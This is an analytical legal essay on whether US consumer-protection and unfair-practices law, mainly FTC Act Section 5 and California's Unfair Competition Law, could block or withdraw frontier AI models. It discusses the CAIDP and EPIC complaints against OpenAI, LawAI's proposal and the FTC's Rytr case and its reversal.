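# Consumer protection and unfair-practices law as a way to block AI launches

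## What unfair-practices law forbids and how it is enforced

Consumer protection law in the United States rests on a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The federal ban is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The states have similar statutes, and their attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, bring most of the government's cases under them. Section 5 doesn't list specific products, so it applies to furnace repair, diet pills and software alike. Congress wrote it long before anyone built a frontier model, meaning an AI model that is among the most capable in existence when its developer trains or releases it.

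In 2026 the FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under these powers, and several states sued OpenAI. Neither the FTC nor any state attorney general can license AI models, so an official who thinks a new model is dangerous must rely on the general ban on unfair practices. It is unclear whether that ban is enough to stop it, particularly before the model has hurt anyone.

Congress made the ban broad on purpose. The original 1914 law covered only unfair methods of competition, and Congress added unfair or deceptive acts or practices in 1938. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC explained that Congress chose general terms because any list of bad practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. Section 5 can therefore apply to AI without mentioning it. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018) exempts banks, airlines and a few other kinds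 of business, but not AI developers. The main limits on an official are the two tests that define "unfair" and "deceptive."

### The unfairness test

"Unfair" had no fixed definition for decades. In 1964 the FTC named three factors: whether a practice injures consumers, whether it violates public policy, and whether it is unethical. In 1980 it made injury the most important factor and dropped the ethics factor, which it said it had never relied on by itself. Congress wrote the injury test into Section 5 in 1994. The FTC may now call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

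One of the FTC's own examples is a 1961 court case about a company whose servicemen took home furnaces apart, then refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. The injury is substantial because the owner loses money or goes without heat. The owner cannot reasonably avoid it because the furnace is already in pieces when the company makes its demand. The practice seems to benefit no one but the company.

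Substantial injury usually means lost money, but it can also mean an unwarranted risk to health or safety, or a small harm to many people. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and hurt feelings ordinarily do not. Because the test covers practices "likely to cause" substantial injury, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. In 1973, for example, it settled a case against Philip Morris, which had distributed free sample razor blades in a way that could have let small children get hold of them. The hardest part of applying the test to a new AI model is probably deciding how large and how concrete such a risk has to be.

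In judging whether consumers could have avoided a harm, the FTC starts by assuming that buyers compare products and look after themselves. It does not expect them to hire experts to test everything before buying, because that would be too expensive for individuals. In weighing benefits, it considers the net effect of a practice and the burdens of a remedy, including any loss of incentive to innovate. This makes it hard to stop a general-purpose AI model, because such a model is useful to many people it will never harm.

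The 1994 amendment also limited the role of public policy. The FTC may treat established policy as evidence of unfairness but not as the main basis for a finding. A commissioner who believed that AI development was moving too fast would therefore need to base a case on an injury rather than on that belief.

### The deception test

The FTC (1983) set out the test for deception in a second policy statement, over the dissents of two commissioners. A company's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

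One seller advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle". The phrase was likely to mislead because it suggested that the antenna was better than others. The seller argued that this was puffery, a boast that nobody takes seriously, but the FTC found that reasonable buyers would give the phrase some credence alongside the seller's other inflated claims. The claim was also material, because how well an antenna works is the main reason to choose one over another. By contrast, "Danish pastry" baked in America is the standard example of a label that would not mislead reasonable buyers, since only a few people would suppose that it came from Denmark.

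The FTC does not have to prove injury separately in a deception case. In its view, a false claim is material if consumers would have chosen differently without it, and that distorted choice is itself an injury. The statement describes injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept". The FTC also does not have to find a customer who was fooled, only to show that the claim was likely to mislead. The text of Section 5 fits this reading, because the injury requirement added in 1994 limits only what the FTC may call unfair. The difference makes some sense, because an official can point to what a deceptive company said or hid. An unfair company may have been candid, and then only the harm separates its conduct from ordinary hard bargaining.

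The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. A false statement about a model's safety could therefore break the law as soon as the developer publishes it, even if no one has been harmed. That would not settle whether an official could stop the model itself or only the statement.

### From a demand for documents to a fine

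The FTC's enforcement process begins with an investigation, generally a non-public one, according to the agency's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). The main tool in consumer protection matters is the civil investigative demand, which the FTC likens to a subpoena in its guidance for businesses. The agency can use it to obtain documents, testimony, physical objects and written answers to questions. A company that objects can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company may keep training and selling its models during the investigation, because a demand for information doesn't prohibit either activity.

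The commissioners can then issue a complaint if they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and they think a case would serve the public interest. Under the U.S. Code, this kind of complaint is for a company that "has been or is using" an unfair or deceptive practice, with no mention of one that is planning to. The phrase "about to violate" appears in a different provision, Section 13(b), which lets the FTC ask a federal court for an injunction.

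The company can then settle or contest the complaint. If it settles, it signs a consent order, which binds it like any other FTC order. It admits no wrongdoing but gives up its right to appeal. The FTC normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. If the company contests the complaint, the case goes to trial before an administrative law judge inside the agency, no sooner than thirty days after the company receives the complaint. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission. If the company loses there, it can appeal to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the FTC's findings of fact if evidence supports them, and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

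If the FTC wins at trial, the company receives a cease-and-desist order to end the practice. The order usually becomes binding sixty days later, unless the Commission or a court postpones it. Even then, the company ordinarily owes no fine. *What can you buy for $51,744*, a post for advertisers by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that the FTC normally cannot get civil penalties just because an advertisement was unfair or deceptive.

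Breaking the order brings a fine. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, but inflation adjustments have raised it to $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data the formula requires. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a single year-long breach could cost up to about $19.4 million. A leading AI developer could absorb that, but it would have more to fear from an injunction compelling obedience, which the court can issue in the same lawsuit.

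A first violation usually carries no fine, but the FTC can seek penalties from a company that breaks one of its specific trade rules if the company knew, or should have known, that the rule forbade its conduct. It can also seek them from a company that knowingly copies a practice the FTC has condemned in a litigated order against someone else. Consent orders do not count, so if one AI developer settled, its rivals could continue the same practice without risking fines on this ground.

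### California's Unfair Competition Law

State unfair-practices statutes follow the same general pattern, but differences in wording can matter a good deal. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is the most important for AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Despite its name, it protects consumers as well as competitors. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 17200* defines unfair competition to include any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice," as well as misleading advertising. Lawyers call the three adjectives prongs, and any one of them is enough for a case.

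A business practice that violates another statute can also violate the unlawful prong of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Under the unfair prong, a court can find a practice illegal even if no other law forbids it, though California courts have not agreed on a single test for unfairness to consumers. The fraudulent prong is similar to the federal ban on deception and depends on whether a practice is likely to mislead the public.

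The California Attorney General lists two remedies, an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. That maximum is a small fraction of the federal one, but it applies to a first offense, with no earlier order needed. If a court counted one violation per misled user, the maximum penalty for misleading a million users would be $2.5 billion. The penalty provision, in Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* (2026), extends to anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so it covers plans in a way that an FTC administrative complaint does not. District attorneys and some city and county lawyers can also bring these cases.

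### Licensing, and what it means to block a model

Under all of these statutes, a business may sell what it likes until an official takes action and proves a case. Under a licensing regime, the business needs approval first. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the company must produce the evidence. Delay by a licensing agency therefore keeps a product off the market, while delay by the FTC leaves it on sale.

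The FTC has something like a licensing power over mergers. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait a set number of days before completing it. If officials ask for more information, the wait is extended, and completing the merger without answering is illegal. Section 5 sets no such requirement for products, so a developer can release a model without telling the FTC.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the legal research group LawAI, considers whether the US government could build a full licensing system for AI from powers it already has. Under such a system, the government would track and license hardware, and would separately license the creation and the dissemination of frontier models. The survey's short answer is "no", although it finds existing laws that might supply parts of the system.

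Newer AI laws have not filled the gap. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes frontier-AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and so fall well short of a permit system. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a federal plan for voluntary evaluation of models before release, with some doubt about how voluntary it would be. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft bill that would give the federal government an express power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

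"Block" is itself an ambiguous word. LawAI's distinction between creating a model and disseminating it is a start, but an official might want any of four things:

1. To stop training, so that the developer never finishes the model. At this stage there is no product and nobody is using it.
2. To stop internal use. The developer has a finished model but may not put it to work on its own code or research.
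3. To stop release, so that the public and business customers never get access. This is what people usually mean by blocking a launch.
4. To withdraw a released model, which by then has users, a record of what it has done and a set of public claims about it.

Unfair-practices law is best suited to withdrawing a released model and least suited to stopping training. The unfairness test requires an injury to consumers, and the deception test requires consumers who could be misled. A model still in training has no consumers, though a company may already be making promises about it. The stage at which an order applies also affects how much it improves safety. A developer could obey an order against release and keep running the model internally for years, unless the order also required it to delete the model. Withdrawal does little once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that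 make up the trained system, because copies remain on other people's computers.

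## The case that existing law can stop a dangerous launch

Some lawyers and advocates think that Section 5 could already hold back a dangerous model, at least for a while. The most detailed version of their argument is in LawAI's July 2024 survey of existing powers, by Charlie Bullock and four colleagues. They concluded that existing powers could not support a full licensing system, but they counted the FTC's consumer protection powers among the five most promising partial substitutes, alongside tools such as export controls and conditions on federal funding.

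### How Section 5 could come to resemble licensing

The argument starts from the words "likely to cause" in the unfairness test, which let the FTC act before anyone is hurt. LawAI supports this reading with a 2015 appeals court ruling in the FTC's case against the hotel company Wyndham.

A second difficulty is that the harm is often done by someone other than the developer. If a criminal uses a model to defraud people, the developer can reply that it only sold a tool. LawAI answers that the FTC can also pursue a company that gives others "the means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The FTC alleged this in 2019 against Devumi, which supplied its clients with automated social media accounts. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be liable when criminals misuse its model in a foreseeable way.

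Devumi is a convenient example because fake accounts have few honest uses, while a frontier model has many. The FTC itself rejected a broad theory of misuse liability in December 2025 in the case of Rytr, an AI writing service, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) recounts.

The third step is the precedent the FTC set in data security. Congress had passed no general law on it, so the FTC used Section 5 to create something close to one. It argued that a company acts unfairly when it fails to take reasonable measures to protect its customers' data. This precedent is helpful for AI because a data breach also involves a criminal. The hacker steals the data, but the FTC faults the company for the precautions it skipped.

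LawAI reports that the vast majority of the data-security cases ended in settlements. The companies agreed to adopt certain security practices and to let outside auditors check their compliance. In several cases they also agreed to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data. The law firm Mintz (2023) considers a November 2011 settlement with Facebook the most notable of the FTC's privacy and security agreements with large technology companies.

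Settling lets a company avoid years of hearings about its own security failures, usually without admitting anything or paying a fine. In return it has to run a compliance program, much of which a careful company would want anyway. The FTC benefits too, because a settlement shows other companies what the agency expects without giving a judge the chance to reject its legal theory.

LawAI ends by applying the same method to AI safety. The FTC would bring a case against a developer that released a model without following good safety practices, then seek a settlement requiring those practices, outside audits and perhaps deletion of the model. If courts accepted that such a release is unfair or deceptive, the FTC could impose "something resembling a licensing regime" one case at a time.

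A settlement over one model could block the launch of a later one. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it helps people carry out cyberattacks, and the FTC obtains a consent order that requires an outside assessment before each later release. The order would come too late to keep the first model from the public, but if the developer launched its next model without the assessment, it would be violating the order, and the FTC could seek daily fines and an injunction.

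The FTC would need a separate order for each developer, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Separate orders are therefore less of an obstacle than they were in data security, where almost every company holds customer data. LawAI also mentions that the FTC could cover all developers more quickly by writing a trade rule, if it could show that inadequate controls were common in the industry.

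However, an AI developer might be less willing to settle than a hotel chain. Most companies can accept outside audits, but an order that delayed a flagship model by six months could cost the developer far more than a lawsuit. It would have good reason to make the FTC prove its case.

LawAI calls its own proposal a stop-gap and thinks the FTC is unlikely to use its powers for licensing. It considers the agency somewhat more likely to help track the creation of models, since the FTC can require companies to hand over confidential information for industry studies without alleging wrongdoing. LawAI doubts that a court would accept the broadest reading of the unfairness test, which appeared in 2021 FTC guidance and treats a model as unfair if it does "more harm than good." It repeats other commentators' view that Section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development, and warns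 that an aggressive FTC campaign could make AI safety a more partisan issue.

### The 2023 complaint against GPT-4

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research organization in Washington, had already asked the FTC to stop a model. It filed a complaint on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4. Earlier that month, its leaders, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, had explained the plan in a published letter (CAIDP, 2023). They wanted the FTC to "hit the pause button" so that institutions and laws could catch up.

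CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) alleges that GPT-4 is "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety" and that OpenAI released it without an independent assessment. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own system card, which describes the model's risks. OpenAI acknowledged there that GPT-4 could lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack and reproduce demeaning stereotypes, and that the model's safeguards were "limited and remain brittle". CAIDP concluded that OpenAI had released the model with full knowledge of the risks.

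OpenAI's published risk assessment is good evidence of what the company knew, but if a developer's own assessment becomes the main evidence against it, other developers may publish less.

The complaint's legal reasoning is thinner than its evidence. In its legal analysis, CAIDP quotes the three-part unfairness test but does not work through it or explain why users could not have avoided the harms and why those harms outweigh GPT-4's benefits. It relies instead on AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and on the Universal Guidelines for AI, which say that an institution must shut down a system it can no longer control. CAIDP calls both "established public policies," but the 1994 amendment does not allow such policies to be the main basis of a case.

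CAIDP argues that the FTC should treat the model's false answers, or hallucinations, as deception, even when there is a disclaimer. That stretches a test meant for a company's own conduct to cover a model's answers, and OpenAI had said publicly that its models make things up.

CAIDP asked the FTC to do the following:

- halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI;
- require an independent assessment before any future deployment, and throughout a model's life;
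- require OpenAI to comply with the FTC's guidance on AI before deploying further;
- set up a public system for reporting incidents;
- begin writing baseline rules for generative AI products.

Together, the first three would have come close to a licensing system for one company. They would have made the FTC's advice to businesses a condition of sale. But they applied only to commercial deployment, so OpenAI could have kept training models and using them internally. An open letter published that week, which Rotenberg signed, went further and called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

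The FTC did not issue the order. A CAIDP representative later told the agency that the group had "not even received an acknowledgement" of its complaint. CAIDP filed a supplement on July 10, 2023, and three days later news broke that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. The Washington Post had obtained the civil investigative demand, which Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) describes as a 20-page request for records.

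The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data or harmed people's reputations through false statements about them. The agency also asked how the company developed and trained its models and assessed their risks, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). Frankfurt Kurnit noticed a clear focus on marketing, including a request for all of OpenAI's public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy.

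CAIDP said that the FTC had opened the investigation it requested and that the FTC's demand closely followed its complaint. The two do overlap, but the FTC is unlikely to have drafted twenty pages of questions in the three days after CAIDP's supplement, so any influence CAIDP had was probably through its March filing. The demand was also much narrower in its aims than the complaint, because it only sought information.

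Even so, it met political resistance. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), a senator complained that the FTC was making OpenAI "snitch" on users who had gotten around ChatGPT's rules. In November, CAIDP filed another 37 pages and again urged the FTC to order safeguards. By October 2024, when a different group asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, the company was selling a newer model, GPT-4o.

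Outside groups have little control over this process. Private parties cannot sue under Section 5, so CAIDP could only ask the FTC to act, and OpenAI did not have to wait for the FTC's answer.

### Khan's position and EPIC's complaint

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, was the best-known official to insist that existing law covers AI. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in an April 2023 FTC press release announcing a joint statement with three other federal agencies. At a discussion that October, her fellow commissioners agreed unanimously that the FTC's long-standing powers allow it to regulate certain uses of AI, according to Mintz.

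In a passage of the joint statement that the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted, the agencies warned more specifically that it may violate the FTC Act "to deploy AI before taking steps to assess and mitigate risks". This is very close to LawAI's last step, since it treats inadequate preparation as a possible violation in itself. But it was a warning, and "may" leaves open what a court would decide.

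Khan's general position has outlasted her time in office. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a policy statement the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026 expressly says that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. A commentary in Tech Policy Press (2026) called the statement's account of the FTC's deception powers "fairly aggressive". Yet Andrew Ferguson, a later FTC chairman, told senators in April that the agency should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). The two positions are compatible, because Section 5 applying to AI companies does not mean that releasing a risky model violates it.

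The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest group in Washington, applied the unfairness test to OpenAI part by part in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). EPIC listed injuries including data leaks, identity theft, discrimination and errors. It argued that consumers could not reasonably avoid these injuries because people do not know whether OpenAI collected their data from the web and cannot get it out of a model unless the company retrains or deletes the model.

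EPIC's most useful contribution is probably its argument that consumers gain nothing from OpenAI's current practices that they would lose if the company collected data and managed risks more carefully. On this view, the FTC should weigh ChatGPT's harms only against what consumers gain from the lack of those precautions, which may be no more than a lower price or an earlier release, and not against the product's whole value. This makes a case against a popular general-purpose model much easier, but it supports an order to add safeguards better than an order to keep the model off the market.

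EPIC also argued that OpenAI gives other companies the means to break the law. OpenAI sells access to its models to outside developers, who build them into products for banking and real estate. EPIC said that these developers cannot repair flaws in the underlying model, and that OpenAI knew about the flaws when it sold them access. Besides testing and independent audits, EPIC wanted OpenAI to delete models that it had deployed with an "impermissible risk" of errors, bias or other consumer harm.

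However, EPIC was concerned with harms such as inaccuracy and bias, not the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers. It criticized OpenAI's safety framework for concentrating on cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, and said that addressing "far-flung existential risks" does nothing about inaccuracy and bias. An official who wanted to block a model because it could help someone build a weapon could use EPIC's reasoning, but would need to show a different injury.

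### Does AI safety resemble data security?

LawAI's comparison works best if the FTC can point to precautions that any competent developer would take. This is often simple in data security, because professionals agree that a company should encrypt payment details and fix known flaws in its software.

AI safety had much less of this in 2023. The OECD principle that CAIDP cited says AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe", but it doesn't specify which tests a developer should run. EPIC could cite a more detailed risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The framework recommends regular safety evaluations and a way to deactivate a system that doesn't behave as intended, but it is voluntary and leaves much to each organization's priorities. EPIC also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in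 January 2025.

The comparison has become stronger since then, because several states now require frontier developers to have safety frameworks. A developer that skipped all dangerous-capability tests would look a lot like a company that never encrypted its customers' card numbers. The harder case is a developer that runs the usual tests, gets worrying results, adds safeguards and releases the model anyway. There is no settled standard for how much remaining risk is too much, and a licensing agency's purpose would be to decide that.

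AI misuse also differs from a data breach in who is harmed. After a breach, the company can usually list the customers whose information the hackers took. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model or heard of its developer. They are still consumers in an ordinary sense, and LawAI's misuse argument could cover them, but their injury is less directly linked to the developer's conduct. Before release, the FTC would also have to predict who will misuse the model and whether the safeguards will fail.

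The difference in remedies matters even more for a launch. A hotel chain can keep renting rooms while it repairs its computer security, so a settlement after a breach still does some good. If a model is dangerous enough to block, letting the developer sell it while auditors examine the safeguards defeats the purpose. For the first model in any such campaign, the FTC would have no earlier order to enforce and would have to persuade a court to stop the release, unless the developer agreed to wait.

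## The case that existing law cannot, or should not, stop a launch

Critics of this approach think that Section 5 exists to stop companies from cheating or injuring their customers, and that selling a powerful tool does neither. They argue that using it to hold back a model would create a licensing system that Congress never passed, with requirements no developer could know in advance. Their best evidence comes from the FTC, which in 2024 banned a small company from selling an AI review-writing tool because of what customers might do with it, and a year later decided that the ban had no legal basis.

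### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that generates more than 40 kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and story plots. The options used to include "Testimonial & Review." According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user picked a tone, typed a few keywords and received up to three reviews. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo," and got a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Unlimited output cost $29 a month.

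Some subscribers generated so many reviews that it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Twenty-four of them generated more than 10,000 each. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month, and another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC brought two charges against Rytr in September 2024. The first was that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers, a theory that LawAI had suggested applying to AI developers two months earlier. The law firm Kelley Drye found this unusual because the FTC normally adds such a charge to a case that also alleges an underlying deception. The second charge was that the tool was unfair, because large numbers of fake reviews were likely to cost shoppers money, shoppers could not tell them from real ones, and the tool had little or no legitimate use to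 weigh against the harm.

The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two, and Rytr settled without a trial. The final consent order, which the FTC approved that December by the same margin, barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr had already withdrawn the feature, so the order mainly restricted what it could offer in future and was, in a small way, a launch ban.

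### The two dissents

The dissenters were Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. Ferguson addressed the deception charge in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), which traces liability for supplying the means to deceive to a 1922 Supreme Court case. A clothing company had falsely labeled its goods as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers who bought from it knew the labels were false. The Court still held the company responsible, because it had given the retailers the means to defraud their customers.

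Later cases mostly involved either goods with no honest purpose, such as punch boards for illegal lotteries, or misleading sales material that someone else passed on to the public. Rytr's tool fit neither description, because a customer could use it to draft an honest review. Ferguson argued that if selling such a tool broke the law, so would selling pencils, printers or billboards.

He accepted that a company selling a tool with both honest and dishonest uses could sometimes be liable, but only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it to violate Section 5. His example was a 1963 case in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using it to pass off clocks the clockmaker had not made, and did nothing.

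Holyoak disputed the unfairness charge in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). She pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted even one of the reviews, and that it assumed users would copy the drafts without correcting them. She also thought the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits. The tool saved time, and it might lead people to write honest reviews they would otherwise never have written. Even an inaccurate draft could help, because someone reading the dog shampoo review might remember that their own dog had started shedding more and warn other buyers.

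This is a strained defense of a subscriber with 39,200 handbag reviews. But Holyoak also objected that the ban took the tool away from honest users, and that objection is much stronger for a frontier model than it was for Rytr.

### Why the FTC reversed itself

The FTC canceled the order on December 22, 2025, during a review of old cases that the White House's AI Action Plan had called for. Both participating commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted to cancel it, and Rytr consented. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopts most of the dissenters' arguments.

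On the deception charge, the FTC listed three situations in which it or the courts had held a supplier liable for someone else's deception:

- the supplier provides deceptive marketing material;
- the product is inherently deceptive;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

The FTC found that Rytr's case fit none of them. Rytr had written no deceptive marketing, and its tool had legitimate uses. The records of customers generating thousands of reviews came closest to showing knowledge, but the 2024 complaint never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using the reviews to deceive anyone. It did not even allege that anyone had published them.

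The unfairness charge failed because the complaint did not contain enough facts to show that the tool had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The complaint also gave no evidence for its claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use, and this claim contradicted its own description of a service that helped people write reviews quickly. The FTC added that consumers benefit from new tools, even though almost all tools have illegal uses. Since it found no violation, it concluded that the ban burdened innovation without protecting anyone.

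The point about benefits seems right. The FTC in 2024 should have explained why benefits to honest users didn't count. The reasoning on injury is less convincing, because the unfairness test covers likely injuries as well as actual ones, and a person who generates 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month probably intends to post some of them. Still, the FTC had no example of a published review, and even one would have answered much of the objection.

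No court has ruled on any of this. Rytr agreed to both the ban and its removal, so nobody argued the other side either time. A later Commission could return to the 2024 theory, and the cancellation does not bind state attorneys general. For now, though, a developer fighting a launch ban can quote the FTC's cancellation order in its defense.

The FTC still brings AI cases. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the agency has pulled back from restricting AI tools but still pursues companies that lie about what their tools can do. Ferguson made the same distinction in 2024, when he dissented in Rytr but on the same day supported a case against DoNotPay, which the FTC accused of deceiving consumers about its AI service.

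### Fair notice

Rytr was a small company with one questionable feature. The wider objection to using Section 5 against a frontier model is that a developer cannot tell beforehand what the law requires. TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, made this argument to the Justice Department in September 2025. Szóka, Sayyed and Jung (2025) wrote in *Comments of TechFreedom* that Congress gave the FTC an extremely vague standard and balanced it by generally withholding fines until the agency has spelled out what it forbids. In 2009 the House passed a provision that would have let the FTC seek penalties for any violation, but Congress dropped it from the final law in 2010. TechFreedom thinks states should not be able to fine companies for novel AI practices either.

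The problem is worse for a general-purpose model than for a furnace repair business. The policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 is mainly about AI companies that secretly distort their models' answers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) expected the industry to object that terms such as "accuracy" and "best output" are not clearly defined, and that a general-purpose system has to balance accuracy against helpfulness, safety and the needs of each user. "Unreasonably dangerous" would be at least as hard to define. A developer could run the customary tests, add safeguards and still lose a lawsuit for not doing more.

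Fair notice is a good argument against fines, but a weaker one against an order to stop. A fine punishes a company for something it has already done, while an injunction governs what it does from now on. TechFreedom's own proposal would generally limit state attorneys general to injunctions. The distinction might not comfort a developer, since it would already have paid to train its model by the time an official objected.

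State law adds to the uncertainty. By TechFreedom's count, thirty states and the District of Columbia tell their courts to interpret their consumer statutes consistently with Section 5. Of the other twenty states, only five have courts that treat federal decisions as persuasive. If one state's court blocked a model under a theory that the FTC rejects, the developer would have to keep the model out of that state or change it for everyone. TechFreedom wants Congress to preempt, or override, these state laws, at least for large AI services. State attorneys general would then enforce the federal standard in federal court, after giving the FTC thirty days' notice.

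### Settlements and the cost of mistakes

LawAI considers it an advantage that the FTC could build up AI safety requirements through settlements, as it did with data security. Holyoak disagrees, and argued in Rytr that the prospect of a settlement lets the FTC advance theories that a court would probably reject. Other companies read the settlement, fear they will be next, and change their products. TechFreedom similarly argues that companies in a fast-moving industry want certainty and may settle a lawsuit that has no merit.

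Both sides describe the same process but disagree about whether it is legitimate. If the requirements are sensible, settlements are a cheap way to spread them. But a practice that no judge has reviewed is a poor precedent for something as drastic as keeping a model off the market, and a developer with enough money to litigate could test it in court.

The critics also worry that enforcement could keep useful products off the market. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research center that applies economics to law and policy, told the FTC in 2026 that the agency's enforcement can err by punishing harmless conduct as well as by missing harmful conduct.

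Ferguson put the worry more strongly in 2024, when he wrote that nobody yet understood generative AI's potential and that the government should therefore hold back. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. His warning weakens the argument for waiting until AI is better understood, though it does not show that Section 5 is the right tool.

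ICLE also relies on competition, since users can leave a chatbot that keeps giving them bad answers. This works for inaccurate answers but doesn't protect the owner of a hacked website, who never chose the model.

### Speech, judges and Congress

A chatbot's answers are words, so the First Amendment may protect them. ICLE argues that an unfairness case over inaccurate answers would treat speech itself as the injury, although the Supreme Court has refused to recognize a general exception for false statements. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, add that the FTC has never policed encyclopedias for accuracy. But ICLE acknowledges that fraud and speech integral to crime are not protected, and an agent that breaks into a computer is doing more than speaking. The harder problem for an official is that an order against a whole model would also stop a great deal of lawful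 speech.

Critics can also ask why a judge with no technical training should decide whether a model is safe. TechFreedom describes a case in which the FTC challenged a book about treating diabetes. The court left the book's untested theories to medical professionals, but said it would have had to assess the claims if the defendants had been selling a medical product. Judges therefore cannot always avoid technical questions. In medicine they can turn to clinical trials, but experts on frontier AI have not agreed on a threshold for acceptable risk.

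Ferguson leaves the question to the legislature, saying "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI." Siskind, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, similarly criticized the July 2026 policy statement, telling CyberScoop that the FTC seemed to be stretching Section 5 to make up for the lack of AI legislation. The draft Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models supports this view, since its sponsors evidently saw a need for an explicit power. But the bill doesn't settle the matter, because Congress wrote Section 5 broadly to avoid having to name each new danger.

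### What Rytr leaves open

A developer that releases a model after its own tests show the model is very good at running scams can expect some customers to misuse it. But under the Rytr order, the supplier must have reason to know that the person receiving the product will use it to violate Section 5, and test results don't identify any such person. If Rytr's records of actual use were not enough, pre-launch tests probably would not be either.

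A rule the FTC proposed in 2024 used looser wording. It would have covered suppliers with reason to know that their goods or services "will be used" for impersonation, with no mention of a particular buyer. A developer with good evidence that scammers were relying on its models might meet that standard.

Copyright law, by contrast, limits liability for products that customers misuse. Ferguson compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court refused to treat as unlawful in 1984 because it had substantial legitimate uses. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that the Court went further in March 2026, when it held that knowing customers infringe copyright is no longer enough to make an internet provider liable. The provider must encourage the infringement or tailor its service to it. The decision does not govern Section 5, but a developer would surely ask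 a court to apply the same reasoning.

The "means and instrumentalities" theory has a further gap because it applies only when the customer's own conduct violates Section 5. A commercial scam does, but building a biological weapon does not obviously do so, which makes the theory least useful for some of the gravest kinds of misuse. It fits better after release, when a developer learns that a particular account is defrauding people and keeps serving it. That would resemble the clockmaker's case, but the natural remedy would be to close the account.

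Rytr leaves more room for an unfairness case, which does not depend on the customer violating Section 5. Test results could supply some of the evidence of likely injury that the FTC lacked in 2024. The FTC also based its charge on Rytr's decision to offer the tool at all, so it did not have to decide whether a company acts unfairly by leaving out a reasonable precaution. That theory is the basis for the data-security cases and LawAI's proposal.

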